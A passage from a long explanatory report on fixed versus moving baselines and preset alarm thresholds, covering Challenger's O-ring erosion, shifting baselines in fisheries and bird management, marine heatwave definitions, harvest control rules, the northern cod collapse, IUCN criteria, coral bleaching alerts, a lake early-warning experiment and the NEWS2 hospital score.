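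O-ring erosion first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. In practice, the limit had moved from no erosion to some erosion. Later flights brought more damage, and sometimes hot gas got past the first ring. Each time, engineers compared the damage with earlier flights and test results, explained it and accepted it. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint the rings sealed, then waived it for flight after flight.

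Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The procedures allowed exceptions, so nobody had to ignore the rules, and each exception became part of the record that people used to judge the next. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and a safe return did not make it acceptable.

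The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's manager for the boosters objected to new launch criteria so late, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The same limit would have been harder to dismiss if NASA had adopted it months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

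The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses the managers. She argued that they followed normal procedure and did not knowingly gamble with lives to keep to a schedule. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow replied that she had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power, and that the managers had simply overruled the engineers. Events in the final months support Perrow. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew, and he was among those who argued against the launch. Vaughan's explanation fits the earlier years better, when the engineers themselves judged the erosion acceptable. A chart that compared every flight with the original design might have helped them then. By January 1986 several of them could see the danger but lacked the authority to stop the launch.

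## Should a baseline stay fixed or be updated?

NASA had the shuttle's original design on file, so it could have compared every flight with that design. Coral reefs and fish stocks have no design specification, so researchers who want a fixed baseline often have to build one from records kept for other reasons.

### What old photographs and catch records can recover

The Florida trophy photographs that Jones reproduces belong to a much larger set. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in pictures of the catch from Key West charter boats. A professional photographer took the older pictures between 1956 and 1985, after crews had hung the day's largest fish on a board at the dock. McClenachan photographed 410 more fish in 2007. She measured the boards, whose size had not changed, and used their height as the scale for measuring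 each fish. She then converted the lengths to weights with standard tables.

The average trophy fish fell from 19.9 kg in 1956–1960 to 2.3 kg in 2007, a drop of 88%, and its length fell from 91.7 cm to 42.4 cm. Most of the decline came from a change in species. Large groupers went from 25% of the fish on the boards in the late 1950s to 12% in 1965–1979, but the average grouper was as long as before. Anyone who tracked only the size of groupers would have missed the decline in their share. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, which averaged less than 40 cm.

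The pictures show only the largest fish, from boats whose captains chose where to go and used the display to advertise, so they are not a random sample of the reef. McClenachan argues the comparison is still fair because the same two companies fished the same kind of reef, within about an hour of the dock, and displayed their catch in the same way. The season could also distort the result, since she took her own pictures only in January and August. But 365 of her 410 fish came from January, and the January trophies of the late 1950s averaged 86.8 cm, about twice the 2007 figure. The series is weakest for 1980–1985, which has only 41 fish.

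Those 41 fish averaged 59.5 cm. A record starting with them would show a 29% fall in average length by 2007, compared with 54% in the full series. Even the full series starts late. McClenachan points out that commercial boats had fished the area's large groupers since at least the 1880s and had reduced its sharks in the 1930s and 1940s.

The fish got smaller, but the price of a day's trip stayed between $40 and $48 throughout, adjusted for inflation, and passenger numbers held steady from 1982 to 2006. McClenachan takes this as a sign that anglers' baseline had shifted. Customers may also have been paying for a day at sea, and she did not ask them.

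Written records can go back further. McClenachan cites a 2006 study that used historical records to estimate that cod biomass on Canada's Scotian Shelf had fallen to 4% of its 1850s level. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound quotes an 1886 account of herring fishing in what is now Washington State. Between 1869 and 1877, one crew often caught 200 to 300 barrels in a night, but after 1877 it caught only about 20 on its best night.

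Catch records like these have biases in both directions. People are more likely to write down a remarkable catch than a dull one, which makes the past look richer. But a fleet that moves to new grounds as the old ones empty can keep its catches up while the stock falls. The herring account comes from a single source, and the shoals may have moved elsewhere, but a tenfold drop is so large that the estimate could be well off and still indicate a decline. A rough estimate can be enough to show that a modern data series began when the stock was already near its low point, which matters to fishery managers who define their limits as a fraction of the unfished stock.

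### Professionals who hold records

Conservation staff have better access to records than anglers do. The main test of whether their baselines also shift is the reserve study from Jones's thesis, published as *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021). The researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers across England who manage or monitor birds, or set targets for them. They asked each person how abundant six species were now, had been at their peak, and ought to be. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers. It did affect how urgently people thought some species needed conservation, but there was a sign of generational amnesia for only one species, and the baseline for that species had risen.

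This is good evidence that new staff at these reserves do not start with lower expectations than their older colleagues. By contrast, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* found shifted baselines among the British public, using online questionnaires about ten bird species. Records may explain the difference, but so may training or a strong interest in birds.

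The interviews compared people with one another, so they could not detect an error that everyone shared. If a reserve's counts began in 1980 and all its staff took 1980 as normal, experienced and inexperienced members would give the same answers. The Dogger Bank objectives went wrong in this way because of the choice of data, not anyone's memory. In a Scripps Institution news release by Aguilera (2009), the oceanographer Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser, said that managers in the Florida Keys likewise took the 1980s for a pristine state, although the most prized fish had already fallen to a small fraction of their natural numbers. He offered no survey of managers as evidence. Still, a British Academy paper on the UK's National Parks treats institutional shifting baselines as a separate problem from personal ones, and the reserve study tested only the personal kind. Records seem to protect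 professionals from shifting baselines only as far back as the date the records begin.

### When the method of measurement changes

An archive can also fail while people are still adding to it. Suppose a weather station has warmed by 0.02°C a year, and its staff replace the thermometer with one that reads 0.4°C higher. The record now shows twenty years' worth of warming overnight, or loses twenty years of real warming if the new thermometer reads 0.4°C lower instead. Nobody can correct this from the record alone, because the gap between the last old reading and the first new one also includes any change in the weather. Replacing the questions in an AI benchmark creates the same kind of break.

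Staff can correct for this by running both instruments side by side before retiring the old one. Both then measure the same weather, so subtracting the old instrument's reading from the new one's cancels the real changes and leaves the offset between the instruments, plus some noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the average of 100 independent pairs gives the offset with a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05°C. Staff can then subtract the offset from all later readings.

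Each further replacement adds error. After nine replacements, with the same overlap each time, the standard error of the link back to the first instrument is 0.05 × √9 = 0.15°C. The method also assumes that the offset is constant. If a new fishing net catches more small fish than the old one, the offset between them will depend on whether the stock is healthy or depleted, so the overlap has to cover a range of conditions.

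If nobody ran such an overlap, the original materials may still help. McClenachan could apply one method to fish caught over fifty years because photographs of them had survived. A list of someone's length estimates would have been much less useful.

Old data are often the least reliable, which complicates the choice of a baseline. Satellite records of sea temperature begin in the early 1980s, and many studies use 1982–2011 as their reference period. Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues report in *Baseline matters* that satellite-era products can disagree widely about the 1980s. A later reference period might therefore be more accurate, but the sea had already warmed further by then.

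A protected place can't replace a record either. Field experiments usually compare treated plots with untouched controls, but the controls change too. In 2015 ecologists from twelve sites of the Long Term Ecological Research network (LTER), a group of research stations, met to discuss this problem. Their report, LTER's *Trajectories of change in long-term experimental controls* (2015), lists forest succession, natural disturbance and global change among the causes, and one of the talks covered growing biomass in the control plots at Toolik, in Arctic Alaska. Untouched plots can still show what a treatment did, but measuring how much the whole landscape has changed requires early records from those plots.

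### The case for updating

A more basic problem with fixed baselines is that they may describe conditions that no longer exist. Suppose an alarm sounds on any day warmer than 90% of days in the baseline period. If temperatures follow a bell curve, that limit is 1.28 standard deviations above the old average. Once the average has risen by that much, the alarm sounds on half of all days, and once it has risen by twice that much, the alarm sounds on nine days in ten.

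If a baseline stays fixed for too long, its alarm can be correct but nearly useless. It sounds in ordinary weeks as well as dangerous ones, so nobody can use it to decide when to close a fishery or open a cooling centre. People will also get used to it, as hospital staff do to monitor alarms, and may then ignore other alarms from the same source. The fixed baseline can therefore cause the inattention it was meant to prevent.

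An outdated baseline also makes forecasts less accurate. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, collects "climate normals", which are 30-year averages for individual weather stations. It used to replace them every 30 years, so 1961–1990 followed 1931–1960. In 2015 its members agreed to update them every decade. WMO's *Recueil par l'OMM des normales climatologiques standard pour la période 1991-2020* (2021), a letter to those members, gives the example of someone estimating energy demand for 2023 to 2025. The 1961–1990 average would probably mislead them, because it describes a colder climate than the one in which people will heat and cool their homes.

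The members kept the old 1961–1990 period as the reference for long-term climate change, to be used "in perpetuity or unless compelling scientific reasons suggest its modification". For the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, WMO uses a third baseline, 1850–1900. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* reports that 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than that baseline.

This arrangement works because the two uses differ. A grid operator wants the best estimate of next winter, while a climate scientist wants to know how much the climate has changed. But it also causes confusion. The letter acknowledges that after a switch to 1991–2020, fewer years may count as "warmer than normal" and more as "cooler than normal", even though the warming has not slowed. It strongly recommends naming the reference period on every product affected. Stockholm University's *SMHI revised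 definition of the climatological normal* adds that people will need reminding that the 1.5-degree goal is measured against 1850–1900, not against any of the normals.

### The dispute over marine heatwaves

Oceanographers disagree about whether the term "marine heatwave" should include heat from long-term warming. Under the most common definition, a marine heatwave is a period of at least five days in which the sea is warmer than 90% of baseline readings for that time of year. In 2023 Amaya and colleagues proposed keeping the term for events that stand out after long-term warming has been removed from the data. Heat measured against a fixed baseline would get another name, such as "total heat exposure". Sen Gupta and colleagues replied that nearly everyone already used a fixed baseline, and that a change would confuse the public and hide the link between hotter seas and damage to marine life.

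Smith and colleagues checked the first 100 results of a Google Scholar search for "marine heatwaves" and found that 96 used only a fixed baseline. Amaya and Sen Gupta both co-wrote the paper, in which the team acknowledges that its members still disagree about the terms.

In *A multiple baseline approach for marine heatwaves*, Giménez, Boersma and Wiltshire (2024) counted heatwaves against both a fixed and a moving baseline. They used daily sea temperatures from the German island of Helgoland, measured with the same methods from 1962 to 2018. The fixed baseline was 1962–1991. The moving baseline was the 30 years ending in the year being assessed, so they compared 2018 with 1989–2018. For 1962–1991, both methods use the same baseline and therefore give the same count.

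| | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves, 1962–1991 | 43 | 43 |
| Heatwaves, 1992–2018 | 110 | 63 |
| Heatwaves, 1962–2018 | 153 | 106 |
| Heatwaves per year, 1962–1991 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Heatwaves per year, 1992–2018 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Severe heatwaves, 1962–2018 | 9 | 3 |

The yearly rate nearly tripled with the fixed baseline and rose by about 60% with the moving one. Using a statistical model, Giménez and colleagues found no trend in the yearly count with the moving baseline. Some rise is expected even with a moving baseline, because the average of the past 30 years lags behind the current temperature of a warming sea. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, a moving baseline of this kind classed 15% to 20% of days as heatwave days, although the limit is designed to pick out 10%.

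The number of heatwaves is a poor measure of how the two baselines differ. The moving baseline has a higher limit, so it split some long heatwaves into several short ones, and each counted as a separate event. Under a fixed baseline, strong warming eventually merges separate heatwaves, so the count falls even as the sea gets hotter. Counting heatwave days avoids both problems.

The choice also changes how individual events are ranked. In the summer of 2018, Helgoland had a 68-day heatwave that peaked at 3.8°C above the seasonal average for 1962–1991. It ranks as "severe" against the fixed baseline but as "strong", one category lower, against the moving one.

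The right baseline depends on how quickly the organisms in question adapt to warmer water. A 30-year moving baseline treats the recent average as harmless. Giménez and colleagues think this roughly suits microbes, which make up about 70% of the sea's living mass and can produce a new generation in days or weeks. Fish and other long-lived animals adapt much more slowly, so a fixed baseline describes their risk better. Smith and colleagues note that reported die-offs and coral bleaching have become more frequent, as a fixed baseline would suggest. They favour a fixed baseline as the cautious choice where nobody knows how fast a species can adapt.

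Their argument is persuasive, and it applies to people too. Moore and colleagues found that Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years, but the same temperatures were still associated with worse moods. People can get used to a condition without being able to cope with it. Updating a baseline therefore requires evidence that the fish, the grid or the patient now copes with the new conditions, not just that those conditions have become common.

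Another remedy for permanent alarms is to keep the baseline and add higher alert levels. The usual scale for marine heatwaves runs from moderate to extreme, in multiples of the gap between the baseline average and the 90% limit. As the sea warms, the lowest level may become permanent while the upper ones stay rare. The US government's Coral Reef Watch recently added three levels to its bleaching alerts for heat stress beyond its earlier scale. Adding levels keeps the old ones comparable, but someone has to keep adding them, and short records make very high limits hard to estimate.

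People who update a baseline can at least keep past results unchanged. Giménez and colleagues judged each year only against the years up to that point, so later data could not change the result. They warn that recomputing the whole series whenever the baseline moves may erase old heatwaves from the record.

### Pairing a moving baseline with a fixed limit

Some systems use both kinds of reference in a single alarm. Just, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *The challenges of implementing hybrid baselines*, propose this for repeated measurements of one person's behaviour, such as memory tests or mood questionnaires taken on a phone. A group average is a bad baseline for an individual. Someone who normally scores far above it can decline sharply and still look better than average. Their hybrid therefore starts with a weighted average of the person's own last n scores:

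b(t) = [w₁x(t−1) + w₂x(t−2) + … + wₙx(t−n)] / [w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ]

Here x(t−1) is the previous score, and the weights w decide how much more the recent scores count than the older ones. A new score triggers an alert if it falls outside the range

b(t) ± k × max(σ(t), σ_min)

where σ(t) is the standard deviation of the person's scores, σ_min stops the range from becoming too narrow, and k sets the sensitivity. Just and colleagues recognise that this baseline will follow a slow decline, which is dangerous because relapses in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder can build up over weeks. They therefore add a limit that is the same for everyone, and the alert sounds when a score crosses either one. A whole night without sleep, for example, would deserve attention in a patient with bipolar disorder even if that patient always slept badly.

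Only the fixed limit catches slow change, and it protects people unequally. Suppose two patients take a monthly memory test, one starting at 90 points and the other at 60, and both begin to lose half a point a month. The fixed limit is 50, the moving baseline is the plain average of the last 20 scores, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each new score will be about 5 points below the moving baseline on average, well inside a range of three standard deviations (15 points). Ignoring noise, the patient who started at 60 reaches the fixed limit after 20 months, while the other takes 80 months and loses 40 points first.

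A third comparison, with each patient's own early scores, would narrow this gap. The stronger patient's first 20 scores would average about 85, because the decline has already begun. An added alert at 15 points below that average would sound for this patient after about 40 months instead of 80. WMO's practice already includes such a comparison, because a weather station's 1961–1990 average comes from that station's own past. The added comparison would be another source of false alarms. Early scores can also mislead, because people improve with practice, and that improvement can hide a real decline. Taking the reference scores after the practice effect has levelled off would be safer.

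Just and colleagues analysed no data, so their hybrid remains a proposal. The hybrid would also be hard to test, because there is usually no independent measure of whether someone's memory or mood has really changed. Just and colleagues recommend at least a hundred measurements per person, and ideally thousands, but admit that this will often be unrealistic. With fewer measurements, the moving baseline is uncertain, and whoever sets k and the fixed limit has to rely largely on judgement.

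## Have limits set in advance protected fish stocks and threatened species?

Fisheries managers have worked with fixed limits for decades. Many now use a harvest control rule, a formula that sets the coming year's fishing rate based on an estimate of the fish stock's size. They agree on the formula before the estimate arrives so that they don't have to argue again about what to do in a bad year.

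A simple rule needs two stock levels and one rate. The levels are fractions of the unfished biomass, the total weight of fish that the stock would have if nobody fished it. Suppose boats may take 20% of the fish each year, a rate of 0.2, as long as the stock is above 40% of its unfished biomass. Below 20% they may take nothing. Between the two levels, the rate follows a straight line:

rate = 0.2 × (b − 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.2)

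Here b is the current biomass as a fraction of the unfished biomass. At b = 0.3 the rate is 0.1. Managers multiply the rate by the current biomass to get the catch limit. If the unfished biomass is 100,000 tonnes, the limit is 8,000 tonnes when the stock is at 40% of that level, 3,000 tonnes at 30% and zero at 20%. If the biomass falls by a quarter, from 40,000 to 30,000 tonnes, the catch limit therefore falls by more than 60%, well before the stock reaches the 20% level.

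The slope also gives people less reason to dispute each estimate. With a single cut-off, a slightly higher estimate could determine whether the fleet fishes at the full rate or stays in port.

This kind of rule can set the limit too high if the estimate of either the current stock or the unfished biomass is wrong. Suppose the real stock is 25,000 tonnes but scientists estimate 35,000. The rule gives a rate of 0.15 and a limit of 5,250 tonnes, when the correct limit is 1,250. Boats that keep to the limit will take 21% of the real stock, more than the rule allows even for a healthy one. An error in the unfished biomass can have a similar effect. If records began after heavy fishing and suggest an unfished biomass of 60,000 tonnes, a stock of 24,000 appears to be at 40% and gets the full rate, when it is really at 24% and should get a rate of 0.04.

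### Do managed stocks do better?

On average, they have. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) presents trends for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. These stocks were growing on average and had reached proposed target levels. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of the assessed stocks. According to the University of Washington, which led the project, the researchers also used management data from about 30 countries and found that more intense management went with healthy or improving stocks.

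But a country that can afford fish surveys can usually afford patrol boats and inspectors too. Even Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), an enthusiastic summary of the findings, attributes the poor state of unassessed stocks to the link between a country's financial and scientific capacity and its ability to manage fishing. Comparing regions can't separate the effect of a catch limit from the effects of everything else well-run fisheries have.

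In 2021 several of the same researchers published a better test, which compared each stock with its own past, so that lasting differences between rich and poor countries mattered much less. They compiled management histories for 288 stocks in 17 regions and looked at how fishing pressure and biomass changed after each new measure. With no measures in place, fishing pressure rose by about 3% to 5% a year relative to its target, and biomass fell by 3% to 4%. Surveys, catch limits and other routine measures slowed both trends. Rebuilding plans, which close a depleted fishery or cut its catch deeply, had the largest effect. According to the model's estimates, fishing pressure fell by more than half in the first year after a rebuilding plan was added to the other measures, and biomass then grew by 5% to 7% a year.

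Harvest control rules had only a slight positive effect on biomass when analysed separately from other measures. This is weaker support for limits set in advance than the headline result suggests, since governments set very different conditions for starting a rebuilding plan. The plans also begin when stocks are low and fishing is heavy, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, and some stocks might have recovered anyway, but the analysis did not correct for this. Still, 69 of 88 stocks under a plan for at least five of the last ten years of data had grown. The plan had failed to stop overfishing in 14 of the other 19.

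The researchers also projected the effects of a rebuilding plan that started whenever a stock fell below half its target and ended once the stock was back above the target. Where routine management was weak, the stock went through repeated cycles of overfishing and rescue, and the average catch was about three-quarters of the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can supply year after year. Where routine management was strong, the plan never had to start. So an emergency threshold can stop a collapse without preventing the overfishing that leads to it.

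All these stocks had formal assessments and were in regions with fairly capable governments. Manal Nader, an environmental scientist in Lebanon who was not involved, told Nature Middle East (2021) that regulation alone could not reduce fishing pressure, and pointed to pollution, lost spawning grounds and invasive species. Limits that are too cautious also reduce the catch unnecessarily. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, noted that some regions had recently tended to take less than the maximum sustainable yield.

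How researchers average assessed stocks partly determines whether they find a recovery. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, calculated the global average in ten ways, four of which showed no recovery. Up to 48% of individual stocks were below their biomass target in 2016, compared with a peak of 57% in 2007. The results looked worse when the target was half of each stock's highest recorded biomass, because the targets in the official assessments are lower on average. The choice of baseline therefore affects both how much is fished and whether that fishing is judged sustainable.

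### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had assessments and catch limits too. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, it aimed for an annual catch of roughly a fifth of the stock. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because there was almost nothing left to catch, and around 30,000 people lost their work.

For much of the 1980s, assessments greatly overestimated the cod stock. They relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because cod gather in dense shoals and the trawlers were good at finding them. The fleet was taking at least twice the intended share of the fish while the figures suggested that the stock was recovering.

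In 1989 government scientists sharply lowered their estimate of the cod stock. Keeping to the target rate would have meant a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers set it at 235,000 because they were worried about fish plants and the towns that depended on them. The system had failed for years to detect the cod's decline, and it did not respond adequately once the estimates improved. Researchers still disagree about how much the unusually cold water of those years contributed, but both failures could have happened without it. Canada had a target rate for the cod but no harvest control rule setting a stock level at which fishing had to stop. Even such a rule would have helped little while the estimates were so wrong. Britten and colleagues cite the cod when they warn that there are strong short-term incentives to follow the most optimistic reading of uncertain data.

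Edgar (2024) looked for similar errors elsewhere. Nobody observes the true biomass of a stock, so the study compared the biomass that scientists reported for a given year with estimates for the same year in later, updated assessments. If the errors were random, later assessments should revise the figures up about as often as down. According to AAAS's *Fishery assessment models*, a news release about the study, assessments across 230 fisheries overstated sustainability, and many overfished species were in far worse condition than reported. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, describe "phantom recoveries", in which a stock appeared to be growing while its real biomass stayed low or fell.

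This is a serious problem for a harvest control rule, because the rule responds to a phantom recovery by allowing more fishing. It also weakens the encouraging trends reported by Hilborn and colleagues, which come from stock assessments. But later estimates also come from models, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025), an interview with the study's co-authors, notes that scientists disagree about how common the bias is. Edgar's proposed remedies include more surveys that don't depend on fishing boats and a "red team" to look for worst-case scenarios.

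A limit set in advance can also be changed later. In 2023 Canada's fisheries department adopted a new model of the cod stock that included older data, and lowered the level below which it considers the stock critical. It then no longer classed the stock as critical, and in 2024 the government reopened a commercial fishery. The new limit may well be the better estimate, but anyone who reads only the official status will see a recovery that came partly from lowering the limit.

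### Adding up losses and adding up heat

A species' population can shrink a little each year without any single year standing out. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the main global register of extinction risk, addresses this in its criterion A by measuring the total decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30% over that period, Endangered if by at least 50%, and Critically Endangered if by at least 80%. The limits are higher if the cause of the decline is understood and has stopped, and its effects are reversible.

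Take a seabird with a generation length of 20 years, whose numbers fall by 1.2% a year. Few surveys could detect that from one year to the next, and even over ten years the loss is only 11%. Over three generations it is

1 − 0.988⁶⁰ = 0.52

so the bird qualifies as Endangered.

However, the period moves forward with time, so earlier losses stop counting. The invented fish stock from the start of this report lost 1% a year. If its generation length is ten years, it will lose 26% in any 30-year period and never reach the 30% limit. After a century it will have lost 63% and still not qualify under criterion A. The slowest steady decline that qualifies over 30 years is about 1.2% a year, so the criterion works much like a rate-of-change alert with a very long window. The stock would eventually qualify under the Red List's other criteria, which cover species with small populations or ranges, but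 only late in its decline.

Criterion A can also be met when nothing has gone wrong. If a new fishery reduces an untouched stock to 40% of its unfished biomass within three generations, the 60% decline qualifies it as Endangered, even though the harvest control rule above would still allow fishing at the full rate.

Corals bleach when heat stress makes them expel the algae that live in their tissue and supply most of their food. To estimate this stress, Coral Reef Watch uses the long-term average temperature of a reef's warmest month as a fixed baseline. It adds up how far temperatures rose above that baseline over the past 12 weeks, counting only those at least 1°C above it. The total is measured in degree heating weeks. Significant bleaching is likely at 4 degree heating weeks, and widespread bleaching and deaths are likely at 8.

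Suppose the baseline is 29°C and six weeks average 29.5, 30.0, 30.5, 31.0, 30.2 and 29.8°C. The first and last weeks don't count because they are less than 1°C above the baseline. The others add 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.2, so the total passes 4 in the fourth week and ends at 5.7.

Mass bleaching rarely happens without unusual heat, so the measure misses few large events, but it often gives false alarms. In *Treating coral bleaching as weather* (2020), Thomas DeCarlo scored bleaching predictions the way meteorologists score forecasts, and found that reefs often reached the nominal bleaching level without bleaching. He improved the measure's skill by almost half with a few changes, such as a nine-week window, different limits for different regions and no 1°C cut-off. The cut-off looks arbitrary, because a reef that stays 0.9°C above its baseline for 12 weeks scores zero, while one that stays 1.0°C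 above it scores 12.

Even a correct alert leaves reef managers with few options, because they can't cool the sea. During the 2023 Florida heatwave, restoration groups moved thousands of corals from underwater nurseries to tanks on land. This saved breeding stock, but the groups couldn't move most of the reef.

### A bat that people counted until it was gone

A Red List category doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean, shows how little good records can achieve on their own. The bat was common in the 1980s. From the 1990s onwards, researchers with ultrasonic detectors recorded its calls in fewer and fewer places, and Australia listed it as critically endangered in 2006. By early 2009, experts thought that perhaps 20 were left. The government approved a captive-breeding attempt that July, but when the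 rescue team arrived in August, it found only one bat and failed to catch it. Nobody has recorded the species since 26 August 2009.

Everyone involved knew that the bat was declining, so the shifting baseline was not the problem. Tara Martin and colleagues argued in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012) that the monitoring was not linked to a decision. A rule could, for instance, have required captive breeding to start once detections had fallen by half. Without one, people treated each new survey as a reason for more research into the cause.

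A trigger might not have saved the bat, since nobody had bred the species in captivity. But the survival of two lizards from the same island, the blue-tailed skink and Lister's gecko, suggests that speed mattered. Park staff began taking them into captivity in 2009 and 2010, while they could still find enough of them. Both species have since vanished from their original wild range and survive because of the captive populations.

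### A lake where the alarm stopped the pollution

Researchers led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia decided in advance which warning statistics would make them stop adding nutrients to a small lake in Michigan. They then slowly added phosphorus and nitrogen until algae began to build up towards a bloom. They also monitored two other lakes, one that received no extra nutrients and one that went on receiving them.

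The statistics come from a theory about tipping points. A lake far from a tipping point recovers quickly from a disturbance such as a storm. As it gets closer, it recovers more slowly, which ecologists call critical slowing down. A simple model describes the lake's distance from its normal state on day t as

x(t) = a × x(t−1) + noise

where a is the share of yesterday's disturbance that remains today. If a is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five days. If a is 0.9, 59% remains. Nobody can see a directly, but as it rises, each day resembles the day before more closely and the swings get larger. The variance is 1 / (1 − a²) times that of the noise, so when a goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3. A monitor can therefore look for rising correlation between days and rising variance while the average amount of algae still looks harmless.

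Pace's team compared these statistics with those of the untouched lake every day until the accumulated evidence passed a preset limit. The comparison removes much of the effect of weather, which both lakes share. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, the University of Virginia (2017) reported, and the bloom reversed once the team stopped adding nutrients. The lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. Co-author Steve Carpenter told PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms* that warnings came two to about six weeks ahead, whereas earlier forecasts had given only a few days' notice.

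An experiment on one lake shows that a warning can come early enough for an action agreed on in advance to turn the lake around, but it can't show how often that would happen. The experiment also didn't compare the statistics with a simpler trigger, such as a fixed limit on phosphorus or algae, which might have stopped the nutrients just as soon. And the researchers controlled the only important source of pollution. In most lakes the nutrients come from farms, sewage and old mud on the lake bed, and nobody can stop these as soon as a warning comes.

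The method also needs a suitable reference lake. *Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems* describes a 2023 trial on three Ohio lakes, in which another group first had to work out which lake could serve as the baseline. In one of the other lakes, the alarm sounded before both blooms peaked, though a warning before the peak may still come after the bloom has started.

Results are much worse in ordinary monitoring data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested several families of warning statistics on plankton records from nine lakes. Only some of the records led up to a tipping point, and guessing would have been right half the time. The best method, which combined information from several species, was right 59% of the time with monthly data (95% range 38% to 77%) and 71% with yearly data (47% to 87%),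 so neither result was clearly better than guessing. The researchers had also chosen the data-cleaning method that gave the best predictions for lakes approaching a tipping point, so someone using the statistics in real time should expect worse results.

One machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching tipping points in monthly data, but it also gave false warnings for 80% of the records without one. At those rates, the study's 44 records with an approaching tipping point and 242 without would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones.

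These failures don't contradict the Michigan experiment. Pace's team had daily readings, a reference lake and a known cause that increased steadily. O'Brien and colleagues had monthly or yearly averages, and found that many sudden changes in their lakes were not tipping points of the kind the theory describes. In such cases critical slowing down may never occur. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, also identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs although no tipping point exists. Several of the nine lakes are deep, so the poor results may not apply fully to shallow lakes, where a recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, finds the strongest theoretical grounds for the method.

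Pace said it would be better to prevent blooms by reducing nutrients from the start than to wait for the alarm.

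## Do early-warning scores that follow a patient's trend save lives?

Pace's team could stop adding nutrients to its lake as soon as the warning came. Hospital staff can often respond quickly too, because nurses take readings several times a day and someone who can act on them is usually in the building. Even so, staff often notice too late that a patient is getting worse. Many hospitals therefore use an early-warning score, a number computed from a patient's vital signs that triggers set responses.

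The Royal College of Physicians published the UK's National Early Warning Score in 2012 and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2. Staff give each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from its normal range, and add 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The maximum total is 20.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
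|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Heartbeats per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
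| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

*Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, by Forster, McKeever and colleagues, sets out the responses that the College advises. With a total score of 1 to 4, the next check is due in four to six hours. At 5 or 6, the nurse tells the medical team at once, asks for an urgent assessment within an hour and checks the patient at least hourly. In practice, staff treat 3 points for any single sign like a total of 5. At 7 or more, the patient is monitored continuously, and a team with critical-care skills assesses them within 30 minutes.

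NEWS2 therefore combines a fixed baseline with thresholds set in advance. Like a Shewhart chart, it scores each set of readings separately, without using earlier ones. A hypothetical patient with a chest infection, breathing room air, illustrates this limitation.

| | 08:00 | 12:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 20 (0) | 22 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 95 (1) | 94 (1) | 94 (1) |
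| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 134 (0) | 122 (0) | 114 (0) |
| Heartbeats per minute | 82 (0) | 96 (1) | 108 (1) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.4 (0) | 37.9 (0) | 38.0 (0) |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

By 16:00 all five measurements have worsened, but the total score is still below 5. The patient's blood pressure has dropped by 20 mmHg without adding a point. The next check may be as late as 22:00. If the patient keeps getting worse at about the same pace, the readings at 20:00 might be 24 breaths per minute, 93% oxygen saturation, a blood pressure of 106 mmHg, 120 heartbeats per minute and 38.2°C. Those readings would total 8 points, taking the patient straight from routine checks to an emergency call.

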